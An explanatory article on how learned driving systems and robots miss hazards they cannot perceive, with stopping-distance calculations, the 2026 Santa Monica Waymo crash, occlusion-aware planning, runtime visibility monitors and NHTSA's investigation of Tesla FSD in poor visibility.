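# When a learned agent must perceive a hazard to avoid it

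## What does it mean for safety to depend on perception?

In robotics, perception is the process of turning sensor readings into an estimate of a machine's surroundings. Some safety measures work without it. A fence around a factory robot protects people whether or not the robot's camera detects them, and a speed limiter caps a lorry's speed whatever is on the road. An automatic brake, by contrast, helps a pedestrian only if the car detects them early enough for the brakes to work. The pedestrian is a hazard in the sense used here, meaning a state or object that can lead to harm unless the agent (the car, robot or other machine that chooses actions) acts to avoid it. This dependence on perception is hardest to check in learned agents, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, because no engineer specified what they should detect and what they may ignore.

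Most of the problem appears when a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a parked van and a pedestrian is about to cross from behind it. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, runs a very similar test. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child-sized dummy moves out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h, by day and by night, into the path of a car travelling at 10 to 60 km/h. Human drivers also face this situation fairly often. In older US government figures cited by *Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving*, the pedestrian was out of the driver's view in 17% of pedestrian deaths from 2005 to 2009.

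### State, observation, history and estimate

The true state of that street includes everything that affects what happens next, such as where the pedestrian is, how fast they are walking, and whether they have looked up. The car has no access to this state. Its sensors provide an observation, which is the set of readings at one moment, and here the observation shows a van. The car also has a history, which is all its observations and actions so far. If the pedestrian walked behind the van two seconds ago, they appear in the history but not in the current observation. The software computes an internal estimate from the history and bases every later decision on that estimate.

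*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned predictive models fail, writes an agent's internal state as zₜ = e(hₜ), where hₜ is the history at time t and e is a learned encoder. Researchers call zₜ a latent state when it is a compact list of numbers produced by training. The equation does not guarantee that zₜ still contains a pedestrian recorded in hₜ. The survey points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting how well a task will go and yet differ in the one variable that decides which action is safe.

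An agent can also represent its uncertainty explicitly as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states given its past observations and actions. It might assign a 95% probability to the space behind the van being empty and 5% to somebody standing there, then update those probabilities with each new observation. The standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

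A belief over possible states helps only if those states include the one that matters. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". If a designer chooses the state variables, the system can track its uncertainty about a variable even when it cannot measure it. But if the variables are learned in training, the representation may omit a quantity that the training observations never revealed, and the system then has no way to track its uncertainty about that quantity.

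### From the sensor to the brake

Suppose the pedestrian now steps out. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which a chain of separate modules handles the response. The perception module detects a new object in the camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), classifies it as a pedestrian, and estimates its position and speed. Estimating speed takes more than one frame, so a tracker has to link detections across frames. A prediction module then forecasts the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, a planning module finds a trajectory that avoids the pedestrian, and a control layer turns that trajectory into braking and steering.

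Any stage can fail, and a collision alone does not show which one did. Wang and colleagues therefore assign a failure to the earliest stage where safety-relevant information went wrong, and leave the cause open when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, if the detector misses a pedestrian and the planner then plots a path through them, that path counts as a result of the missed detection rather than a second fault.

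Many perception errors also make no difference to safety. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors on two public driving datasets by how much braking or steering each would require of the car. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Even a long miss can be minor. In one example, the perception software missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but avoiding it required only mild braking, at most 2.4 m/s², because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Standard detection scores, which roughly count missed objects, are therefore a poor guide to danger.

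### Where three kinds of design can lose a hazard

A modular system can lose information about a hazard at the interfaces between its modules. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that these interfaces often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. A pedestrian's turned head or half-lifted foot may be clear in the image, yet the module that predicts the pedestrian's next step may never receive that information. Errors can also pass from one module to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially to a collision. An advantage of the modular design is that engineers can inspect the data at each interface and check whether the system detected the pedestrian.

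End-to-end systems were developed largely because modular systems pass only limited information from one module to the next. In the strictest sense, an end-to-end system is a single network that maps camera images straight to steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any system whose learned parts are optimised together for the final driving behaviour. Many of these systems keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space. Training determines which sensor information influences the driving. If hidden or half-visible pedestrians were rare in the training data, the network may not have learned to preserve the faint cues that reveal them. A network that maps images straight to steering also has no object list where an engineer could notice that these pedestrians were missing.

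Self-driving companies disagree about how much this matters. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says that pure versions do not meet its safety bar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes. Axios observes that the standards Waymo is asking for also favour a company with Waymo's head start. The companies' designs differ less than the dispute suggests, though. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that trains end to end and passes learned representations between its components, while also outputting explicit objects that can be checked. Such a check can catch a bad plan around a detected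 pedestrian, but it can do little about a pedestrian missing from every sensor's data. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, concedes the general point to Axios: "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much".

The third kind of agent plans with a latent world model, a learned model that predicts how its situation will change with its actions. It encodes the history into a latent state, rolls that state forward under several candidate actions, and picks an action whose predicted outcome looks good. This adds two ways to lose track of the pedestrian. The encoder can drop them during compression, and the prediction step can make them fade or move wrongly even when the encoder kept them. Wang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a robot approaches an obstacle it cannot currently see. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path,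 and the planner, working correctly from that prediction, selects it. By the time the error becomes apparent, the robot may be too close to stop.

### Four ways to miss the pedestrian

Occlusion is the simplest way for an agent to miss a hazard. A van can hide a pedestrian from sensors that are working perfectly. The agent's own body can also block its view, as when a robot arm reaches in front of its camera.

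Sensing is impaired when the pedestrian is in the open but low sun, heavy rain or dirt on a lens leaves too little information about them in the observation. Waymo argues for carrying several types of sensor because they fail in different conditions. Radar can detect things through rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view, while only the camera can read a sign or the colour of a light. Sensing is also impaired when a reading arrives late, because the street may have changed since it was taken.

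In misclassification, the system detects something but assigns it to the wrong category. It might mistake a pedestrian who is wearing a dark coat and standing close against the van for part of the van. The shape is in the object list, but the prediction module forecasts that it will stay still. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes a similar "clutter" condition, in which a dark SUV is parked just beyond the line the pedestrian walks.

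Perceptual aliasing occurs when two different states of the world produce the same observation. It can happen even when nothing is hidden, blurred or mislabelled. For example, a pedestrian standing beside the van, in full view and correctly classified, may be waiting for the driver to unlock it or about to step into the road. The two cases produce identical images but require different actions. Earlier observations can sometimes distinguish them, provided the agent's internal state has retained the relevant information. If the pedestrian was locking the van a moment ago, for instance, they are leaving it.

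The categories overlap. An occluding van also creates aliasing, because the view from the road is the same whether the space behind the van is empty or occupied. The categories are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Cleaning the lens doesn't reveal what is behind a van, nor can a better classifier distinguish two situations that look the same.

### False-safe errors and false alarms

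Whatever the cause, the resulting mistake is one of two kinds. In a false-safe error, the agent judges a dangerous situation to be safe, as when the car drives on towards the pedestrian. In a false alarm, it judges a safe situation to be dangerous, as when the car brakes for a shadow.

False alarms can also be dangerous. Kaul and colleagues show a tracking system that reported a phantom object about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. By their measure, the unnecessary braking added up to about 26 km/h of lost speed, and on a busy road a car that slows for no reason is a hazard to whoever is behind it. Regulators therefore look for both missed hazards and false alarms. The US Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal for an automatic emergency braking standard included a false-activation requirement as well as pedestrian tests. One false-activation scenario uses a steel trench plate,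 a rectangular plate that often covers unsafe pavement during road construction.

The two errors trade off because most detectors produce a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Pedestrians usually score higher than shadows, but the ranges overlap. Lowering the threshold lets the car brake on weaker evidence, so it detects more pedestrians but also brakes for more shadows. With the same sensors and model, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors.

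Better information can improve both, and Kim and colleagues measured this in a robot experiment. An arm tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, over a plate, and the controller was supposed to stop any pour that would spill. The researchers compared a version that used only a camera with one that also had touch sensing, and set each version's threshold to allow a false-safe rate of about 12%. With a filled bottle, each version allowed the pour in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the version with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only version allowed 18%. The camera could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so the camera-only version could be equally safe only by refusing most pours.

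### Late perception

So far a hazard has been either perceived or missed, but a moving machine also needs time. If v is the car's speed, t the delay between the hazard coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and a the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. The first term is the ground it covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking itself. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², that comes to 7.5 + 16.1, or about 24 metres.

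If the pedestrian steps out 24 metres ahead and the car detects them on time, it stops just short. If detection comes 0.6 seconds late, the car covers another 9 metres at full speed and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. If it comes 1.1 seconds late, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes act and hits them at the full 54 km/h. A log would show that the system detected the pedestrian, but the outcome is the same as if it had not.

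A lag of 0.6 seconds is realistic for a system under stress. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead vanish from perception during highway driving for at least a little over 0.4 seconds. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. These crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a perception system partly on how long it takes to perceive an object that has entered the critical area, and penalizes longer delays more heavily. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov was referring to the parked-car case when he told the newsletter Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems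 are more similar than people think*).

However, faster perception can shrink only the first term of the formula. Braking from 15 m/s takes 16 metres even with no delay. If the pedestrian steps out from behind the van 12 metres ahead, the car cannot brake in time, however good its detector is. To stop in time, it would have needed to be going slower before the pedestrian came into view.

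## What can an agent do about hazards hidden from its sensors?

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is a preliminary summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo, and hurried across the road between that vehicle and a large SUV stopped in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but struck her near its front-right headlight. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

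The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the scene a little differently in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In its account, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Either way, a tall stationary vehicle hid the girl until she was close to the car's path.

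Waymo presented the crash as evidence of good driving. Its post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, points out that outsiders can hardly verify this because Waymo has not released video of the crash.

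### The case for slowing down earlier

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that Waymo compared the car with the wrong driver. He argues that a careful human who saw a school, a drop-off queue and a crossing guard would have slowed down before any child appeared. Koopman links Waymo's claim to a model called NIEON, which stands for a driver who is non-impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo engineers Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in an earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, that the model estimates how fast an attentive driver responds once another road user does something surprising. In some ways this is a high standard, since every real driver looks away sometimes. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced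 the driver who had to respond. But it covers only the response after the surprise begins, so it does not measure whether the driver should already have been going slower.

Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports another of Koopman's arguments, that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Some facts favour Waymo, though. The car was travelling well below the 25 mph speed limit where the crash happened. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports a preliminary police finding that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. However, the NTSB places the crash only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone.

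NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children around it, the same question Koopman raised. In March the NTSB was still working to determine the probable cause. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November in Claims Journal, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

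### What a slower approach could have changed

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much the approach speed mattered. It is an illustration and not a reconstruction, because it relies on an assumed braking rate and an assumed delay. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the speed at impact, u:

u² = v² − 2a(D − vt)

D is the distance between the car and the girl's path when she came into view, and v, t and a are again the car's speed, the delay and the deceleration. Waymo's figures are v = 7.6 m/s (17 mph) and u = 2.7 m/s (6 mph). If the deceleration and delay were the same as in the earlier example, 7 m/s² and 0.5 seconds, the car covered 3.8 metres before braking and 3.6 metres while braking, so D was about 7.4 metres.

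On these assumptions, the car needed 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph. It had half a metre too little, which is enough to result in an impact at 6 mph. From 16 mph it would have stopped in time. The highest safe approach speed hardly depends on the assumed delay, staying between 15.9 and 16.4 mph for any delay from zero to one second.

By the same calculation, Waymo's hypothetical human driver, who hits the girl at 14 mph, has a reaction delay of about 0.8 seconds, 0.3 seconds longer than the car's. Approaching at 13 mph, that driver would have stopped before reaching her. These figures support both Waymo's claim that its car's quicker reaction made the impact much gentler and Koopman's claim that a modest reduction in speed could have done more.

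The calculation leaves out the girl's movement. She came from the car's left and the car hit her with its right-hand side, so she had almost crossed in front of it. A car arriving slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

### Planning for people who may not be there

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three earlier, similar crashes from 2023 and 2024, in which a city bus, a delivery truck and an SUV each hid another road user from a Waymo. The crash reports assign no blame, and the human drivers involved did not avoid the collisions either.

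Occlusion-aware planning is an attempt to build the missing caution into the software. When the car is about to pass a parked van, the planner traces lines of sight from the sensors past the van's edges and marks everything behind the van as unseen. It then places hypothetical road users in the unseen region, usually at its edge, because someone there could emerge soonest. It calculates where each of them could be at every moment over the next few seconds, then chooses a speed from which the car can stop before entering any space that one of them could have reached.

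The third step does most of the work. The set of places and speeds that a road user could have reached by a given time is called a reachable set. Nyberg and colleagues keep one list of the road users the car can see, S, and one set of possible states for those it cannot see, H. At each step they update the hidden set roughly as follows:

H′ = { g(y, m) : y in S or H, m any permitted movement, g(y, m) outside the field of view }

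The function g gives the state a road user reaches by making movement m from state y. The update considers every movement that each possible road user might make and keeps in the hidden set anyone who would still be out of sight. It also covers people who were visible and then walk behind something.

Because the planner carries this set forward in time, it can use earlier observations. If the space behind the van was in clear view and empty one second ago, a person who runs at no more than 2.8 m/s can be at most 2.8 metres inside it now. If a fast car approaching a junction from behind a building should have appeared by now and none has, the planner can also discard the states in which one was coming. Without this memory, it would have to assume at every moment that somebody could be anywhere in the hidden area and already moving at full speed.

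### From a line of sight to a speed limit

The simplest speed limit comes from the sight distance. If a pedestrian could appear 12 metres ahead, a car with the same braking and delay as above can go no faster than 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) to stop in time.

Passing a parked van is harder, because a person can step out just in front of the bumper. In that case what protects them is the gap between the side of the van and the path of the car. Let g now stand for the width of this gap and w for the person's speed. They reach the car's path g/w seconds after coming into view. By then the car must either have stopped short of them or have got its front past them. The worst moment for them to appear is when the car is just too close to stop, and at that moment it must be able to cover its whole stopping distance, at its current speed, within g/w seconds. This gives t + v/2a ≤ g/w, or

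v ≤ 2a(g/w − t)

With a gap of 1.5 metres and a child walking at 5 km/h, the limit is 8.1 m/s (29 km/h), which is a reasonable speed for a residential street. If the child runs at 2.8 m/s, the limit falls to 0.5 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. (Even then, the child could still run into the side of the car.)

So the result depends heavily on what the planner assumes about people it cannot see. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, requires a car to be cautious where visibility is limited. Under RSS, designers assume reasonable limits on how others behave, such as a maximum speed, and the car must drive so that it can respond properly to anybody within those limits, rather than to every conceivable hidden person.

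Setting the limits requires a judgement about people that no theorem can settle. Nyberg and colleagues aim to guarantee that the car avoids hidden road users who comply with the rules. Outside a school, a child might foreseeably hurry between queuing cars, away from the crosswalk. She may not be complying with the rules, so a planner could satisfy its proof without accounting for her.

### Worst cases and probabilities

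The method described so far is set-based, so it checks whether a collision is possible and ignores how likely it is. Its advantage is that it provides a guarantee if its assumptions hold. One assumption, which Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge is demanding, is that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. The guarantee therefore covers hazards hidden by occlusion, but not hazards the car misses for other reasons.

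Probabilistic planners weigh each possible hidden road user by how likely they are to be there, often by treating the problem as a POMDP. They can drive faster past a van on an empty industrial road than past the same van outside a school. Koopman says a careful driver uses this kind of context. These planners can miss rare events because many of them cannot consider every possible future and instead sample futures at random. If a pedestrian steps out once in a thousand passes and the planner samples 100 futures, about nine times in ten no sample will include a pedestrian, and the plan will not account for one.

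Nyberg and colleagues combine likely predictions with worst cases. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures. In the main branch, visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from hiding. The planner optimises for this branch but also prepares a fallback for the worst case in the reachable set. The car therefore keeps moving past the van as long as it could still stop if somebody appeared.

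They also argue that the planner has to account for the safety check from the start. Commonly, one component plans the route and a separate safety filter monitors the plan, intervening when it becomes dangerous. If the planner doesn't account for hidden road users, the filter has to intervene late, often with hard braking. A planner that accounts for the filter can ease off the accelerator early and lose less time.

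### Tests on robots and in simulation

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a safety filter that accounts for hidden road users and reports a test on wheeled robots. The test re-created a real accident in which a bus had hidden an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. With an ordinary filter, one robot kept to its planned course while a second robot was out of sight, reacted too late and collided with it. With the new filter, the first robot steered away from the hidden region before it had detected anything and reached its goal. In randomised simulations, the new filter also had the highest success rate of the methods that treat safety as a strict constraint. It needed only a few milliseconds per decision, which matters because it has to run again every time the view changes. The robot test demonstrates the idea well, but it is a single staged scene, and the filter's guarantee covers only the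 hidden movements included in its prediction.

Real emergences are too rare and too dangerous to collect in large numbers, so researchers also generate them. *OnCue* (2026) adds pedestrians and cyclists to recorded traffic, making them emerge from roadside parking, from behind stopped vehicles or from gaps in a queue, as the girl in Santa Monica did. The tester chooses when the hidden road user should come into view, and the software calculates the starting position and speed. It rejects a request if no hidden stretch of route exists or if the person would have to move faster than people can. By choosing the timing, the tester can make the same scene slightly harder each time and find the point at which the car fails.

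Learned driving models need examples of caution as well. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a scripted expert driver for streets where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle. (A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in images and text and outputs actions.) The expert brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to slow to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before its front bumper reaches the obstacle. If a pedestrian appears, it brakes at up to 8 m/s² after a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds. From 4 m/s, it needs 3 metres to stop at full braking, including the distance travelled during the delay.

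Each scene has a control version with no emergency, in which the expert slows down in the same way, passes the obstacle at 4 m/s and then speeds up again. The pairing makes sense because a driver approaching the obstacle cannot know which version they are in. A model trained only on the scenes with a pedestrian might learn to wait for a pedestrian to appear before slowing.

### The cost of caution

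Driving like this takes time. If a car travelling at 15 m/s followed the scripted expert's rule past a single van, held 4 m/s for 10 metres and then accelerated at the expert's 1.5 m/s², it would lose about 6.5 seconds. On a street lined with parked vehicles it would stay slow the whole way, and the drivers behind it would have to brake or overtake. Passengers would soon stop using a taxi that did this everywhere, so a company that wants to stay in business will relax the assumptions until the car drives acceptably. Waymo and its critics mainly disagree about how far and where to relax them.

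Moving sideways often delays a car less than slowing down. In the formula for the parked van, widening the gap g from 1.5 to 2.5 metres raises the car's limit for a running child from 0.5 m/s to 5.5 m/s (20 km/h), because the child is visible for longer before reaching the car's path. Koopman suggests that a careful driver might also have slowed or moved over in the lane in a different crash, where somebody who had just parked opened a door into the path of a robotaxi run by Zoox, another self-driving company. Moving over requires an empty lane beside the car, and in Santa Monica the queue of traffic stood in the only lane to the left.

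The car can also be more cautious where visible cues suggest a hidden hazard. It may not see the child behind the SUV, but it can see a crossing guard, a group of children and a line of cars with their doors opening. Slowing to walking pace beside every parked vehicle in a city is impractical, but doing so for two blocks around a school at half past eight in the morning delays the car very little.

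### Getting a better view

Sometimes the agent can act to shrink the hidden region. Drivers do this at blind junctions when they creep forward until they can see round the corner, and the last metre or two matters most. Suppose a building stands 4 metres to the right of the car's sensor, and the nearest lane of cross traffic runs 3 metres beyond the front of the building. When the sensor is s metres short of the building's front, the car can see 4(1 + 3/s) metres along that lane. It sees 6 metres of the lane from 6 metres back, 10 metres from 2 metres back, and 28 metres from half a metre back. Seeing 28 metres gives two seconds' warning of a vehicle doing 50 km/h.

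Creeping has its own risk, because the front of the car enters the junction before a sensor on the roof does. If that sensor sits 2 metres behind the bumper, then by the time it can see 28 metres the bumper is already 1.5 metres into the cross street. Sensors at the front corners reduce the problem. The planner must also be able to predict the benefit of creeping. One that uses only its present observation treats creeping as a slow movement towards danger. The tree that Nyberg and colleagues use includes future observations, so it can account for the better view the car will have after moving.

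Creeping helps less with parked vehicles, since the car would have to repeat it at every gap. Another vehicle or a roadside camera may already have the view that the car lacks, and engineers have proposed sharing it by radio, which is called vehicle-to-everything communication. In Santa Monica, a school surveillance camera recorded part of the scene, and the NTSB has used the footage. If software had been analysing that video and broadcasting the positions of pedestrians, the Waymo might have received the girl's position before she came into view.

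A shared report also has to be recent and trustworthy. A running child covers 1.4 metres in half a second, so the planner has to enlarge the area where the child might be to allow for the message's age. If a roadside sensor reports that it can see the whole space behind the SUV and that the space is empty, the planner can remove that space from its hidden set. A missing message is harder to interpret, because there may be no child or no working sensor, so the car has to approach as slowly as it would without the radio.

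## Can a system tell when it cannot see?

A missing radio message is ambiguous, and so is an empty list from a car's own object detector, which takes in an image and lists the objects it finds. The list is empty when the road is empty, but also when low sun has washed out the part of the image that contains a stopped lorry. The planning software receives the same input in both cases.

How much an empty list is worth depends on the detector's miss rate, m, which is the probability that it reports nothing when a vehicle is there. Suppose that on some stretch of motorway there is a 20% chance of a slower vehicle within the next 150 metres. By Bayes' rule, and ignoring false alarms, the chance that one is there despite an empty list is

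P = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

In clear air m might be 1%, which makes P about 0.25%, and the car can reasonably carry on. In a dust cloud m might be 90%, which makes P 18%, nearly as high as before the car looked. The system therefore also needs to judge how well it can currently see in order to interpret the list. Engineers use the term "runtime monitor" for software that makes such judgements while the machine is operating.

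### How a monitor can judge the system's sight

The most direct method is to inspect the image. Dirt on a lens stays in the same place while the scene moves past it. Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, and fog reduces contrast. Software can measure each of these, and if it detects a likely problem that the car can fix, it can run the wipers or change the exposure and check whether the picture improves. But these checks measure picture quality, which is only loosely related to whether the detector can find hazards. Glare might cover 2% of the image and hide the one vehicle in the car's path. A smooth grey area could be fog or an overcast sky.

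Another option is to use the detector's own confidence. A detector is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 80% of the objects it reports with a score of 0.8 are really there. But only detected objects get scores, so a lorry that the detector missed has none. Calibration also depends on the data used to establish it, so scores that were accurate in clear weather can be far too high in fog.

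Engineers can also train several networks for the same task, each from different random starting values, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. If five networks each miss a vehicle 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If the same glare causes all their misses, they will miss it together once in ten cases, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the road is empty. Networks that share a camera and a training set are probably closer to the second case.

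A monitor can instead ask whether the input resembles the training data. This works best when the impairment is something new, such as an unusual crack in the lens. It can fail in two ways with weather. If the training data contained plenty of fog, a foggy image is familiar, yet the car still cannot see through it. And measures of familiarity can be badly wrong. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the photographs themselves. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its rating, which is a worrying result for anyone hoping to detect fog this way. (Some safety filters for robots use a related measure, treating situations in which their learned model is uncertain as unsafe.)

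Comparing different types of sensor avoids the problem of shared errors. Low sun, for example, can impair a camera but not radar. If radar reports a large object 60 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, because radar can also mistake a bridge or a metal plate for an obstacle. The comparison also fails when both sensors miss the hazard. Adding lidar only partly guards against this, since dense fog or dust scatters its pulses.

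A car that has only cameras can check how well it sees by comparing what it detects with what it expects to detect. If it can usually detect lane markings 80 metres away and now loses them at 30, visibility has probably dropped. Similarly, a vehicle that was ahead a moment ago and has not turned off must still be there, so its disappearance from the object list is a warning. This check can't help with a vehicle that the system never detected.

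### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The largest public case about this second judgement concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver is supposed to watch the road. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to identify when camera visibility is inadequate.

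NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the case, covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By the time the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. The case then covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

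At that stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. So the system failed both to track vehicles and to warn the driver in time that its cameras were impaired.

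Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla apparently did not expect it to make a difference in the other six. NHTSA said it was concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and listed six more recent incidents for analysis.

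Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot show how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare. That would require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions and how often human drivers crash in them. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. The cases do show a particular way of failing, which Tesla, in its own review, expected its update to address only partly.

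### What NHTSA asked, and Tesla's photon-counting claim

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. Answers to several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), would provide the evidence needed to judge a monitor. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It asked for correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of Tesla's monitoring software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, and which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise.

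Tesla's main public answer on glare is a feature it calls "direct photon-counting". On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said the feature eliminated the degradation that glare causes. Musk has described it as bypassing the processing that normally turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a picture. The idea is plausible, because that processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. But raw readings can't restore detail where a pixel has already reached its maximum, or recover light that dust or fog scattered before it reached the lens. Seeing better in glare also doesn't give the system a way to recognise when it still can't see.

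Outsiders cannot check how well the feature works. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on it in July 2025, but Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to withhold the marked contents, including data from low-visibility situations, arguing that their release would help competitors. Tesla's earlier *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) sought the same protection "in perpetuity" for its first answers to the investigation. A year after the presentation, NHTSA was still asking how much photon counting reduces glare, which cars have it, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

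Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer the July questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24, including those about photon counting and the individual crashes. By early December, NHTSA did not appear to have announced a recall or the closure of the case.

### How much warning a driver needs

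Even a correct alert is useless if it arrives too late. Suppose the car's view deteriorates when there is a stationary vehicle ahead. The delay in the stopping-distance formula now has three parts: the time the monitor takes to detect the deterioration (t₁), the time from detection to the alert (t₂), and the time the driver takes to respond and brake (t₃). At 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking at 7 m/s² takes 64 metres. If t₁ is 1 second, t₂ is half a second and t₃ is 2.5 seconds, the car travels another 120 metres before the brakes act. It therefore needs 184 metres to stop, measured from the point where its view deteriorated.

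These times are illustrative. NHTSA asked Tesla for the actual intervals from an obscured view to recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement, and for any research on driver reaction times. On the assumed figures, the driver can stop in time only if the alert comes at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach the stationary vehicle. If it comes 3 seconds before, the driver starts braking with 15 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 95 km/h. A quicker driver, who responds in 1.5 seconds, still hits it at about 59 km/h.

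Warning earlier, on weaker evidence, would raise more false alarms, and these can outnumber true ones because real impairment is rare. If one minute in a thousand is impaired, a monitor that catches 95% of impaired minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones would produce about one true alarm and ten false ones per thousand minutes of driving. Drivers would learn to ignore them.

Designers can respond by making the alert less intrusive, but that makes it easier to miss. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested how they affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. A silent yellow message could easily lengthen t₃ if the driver is looking elsewhere.

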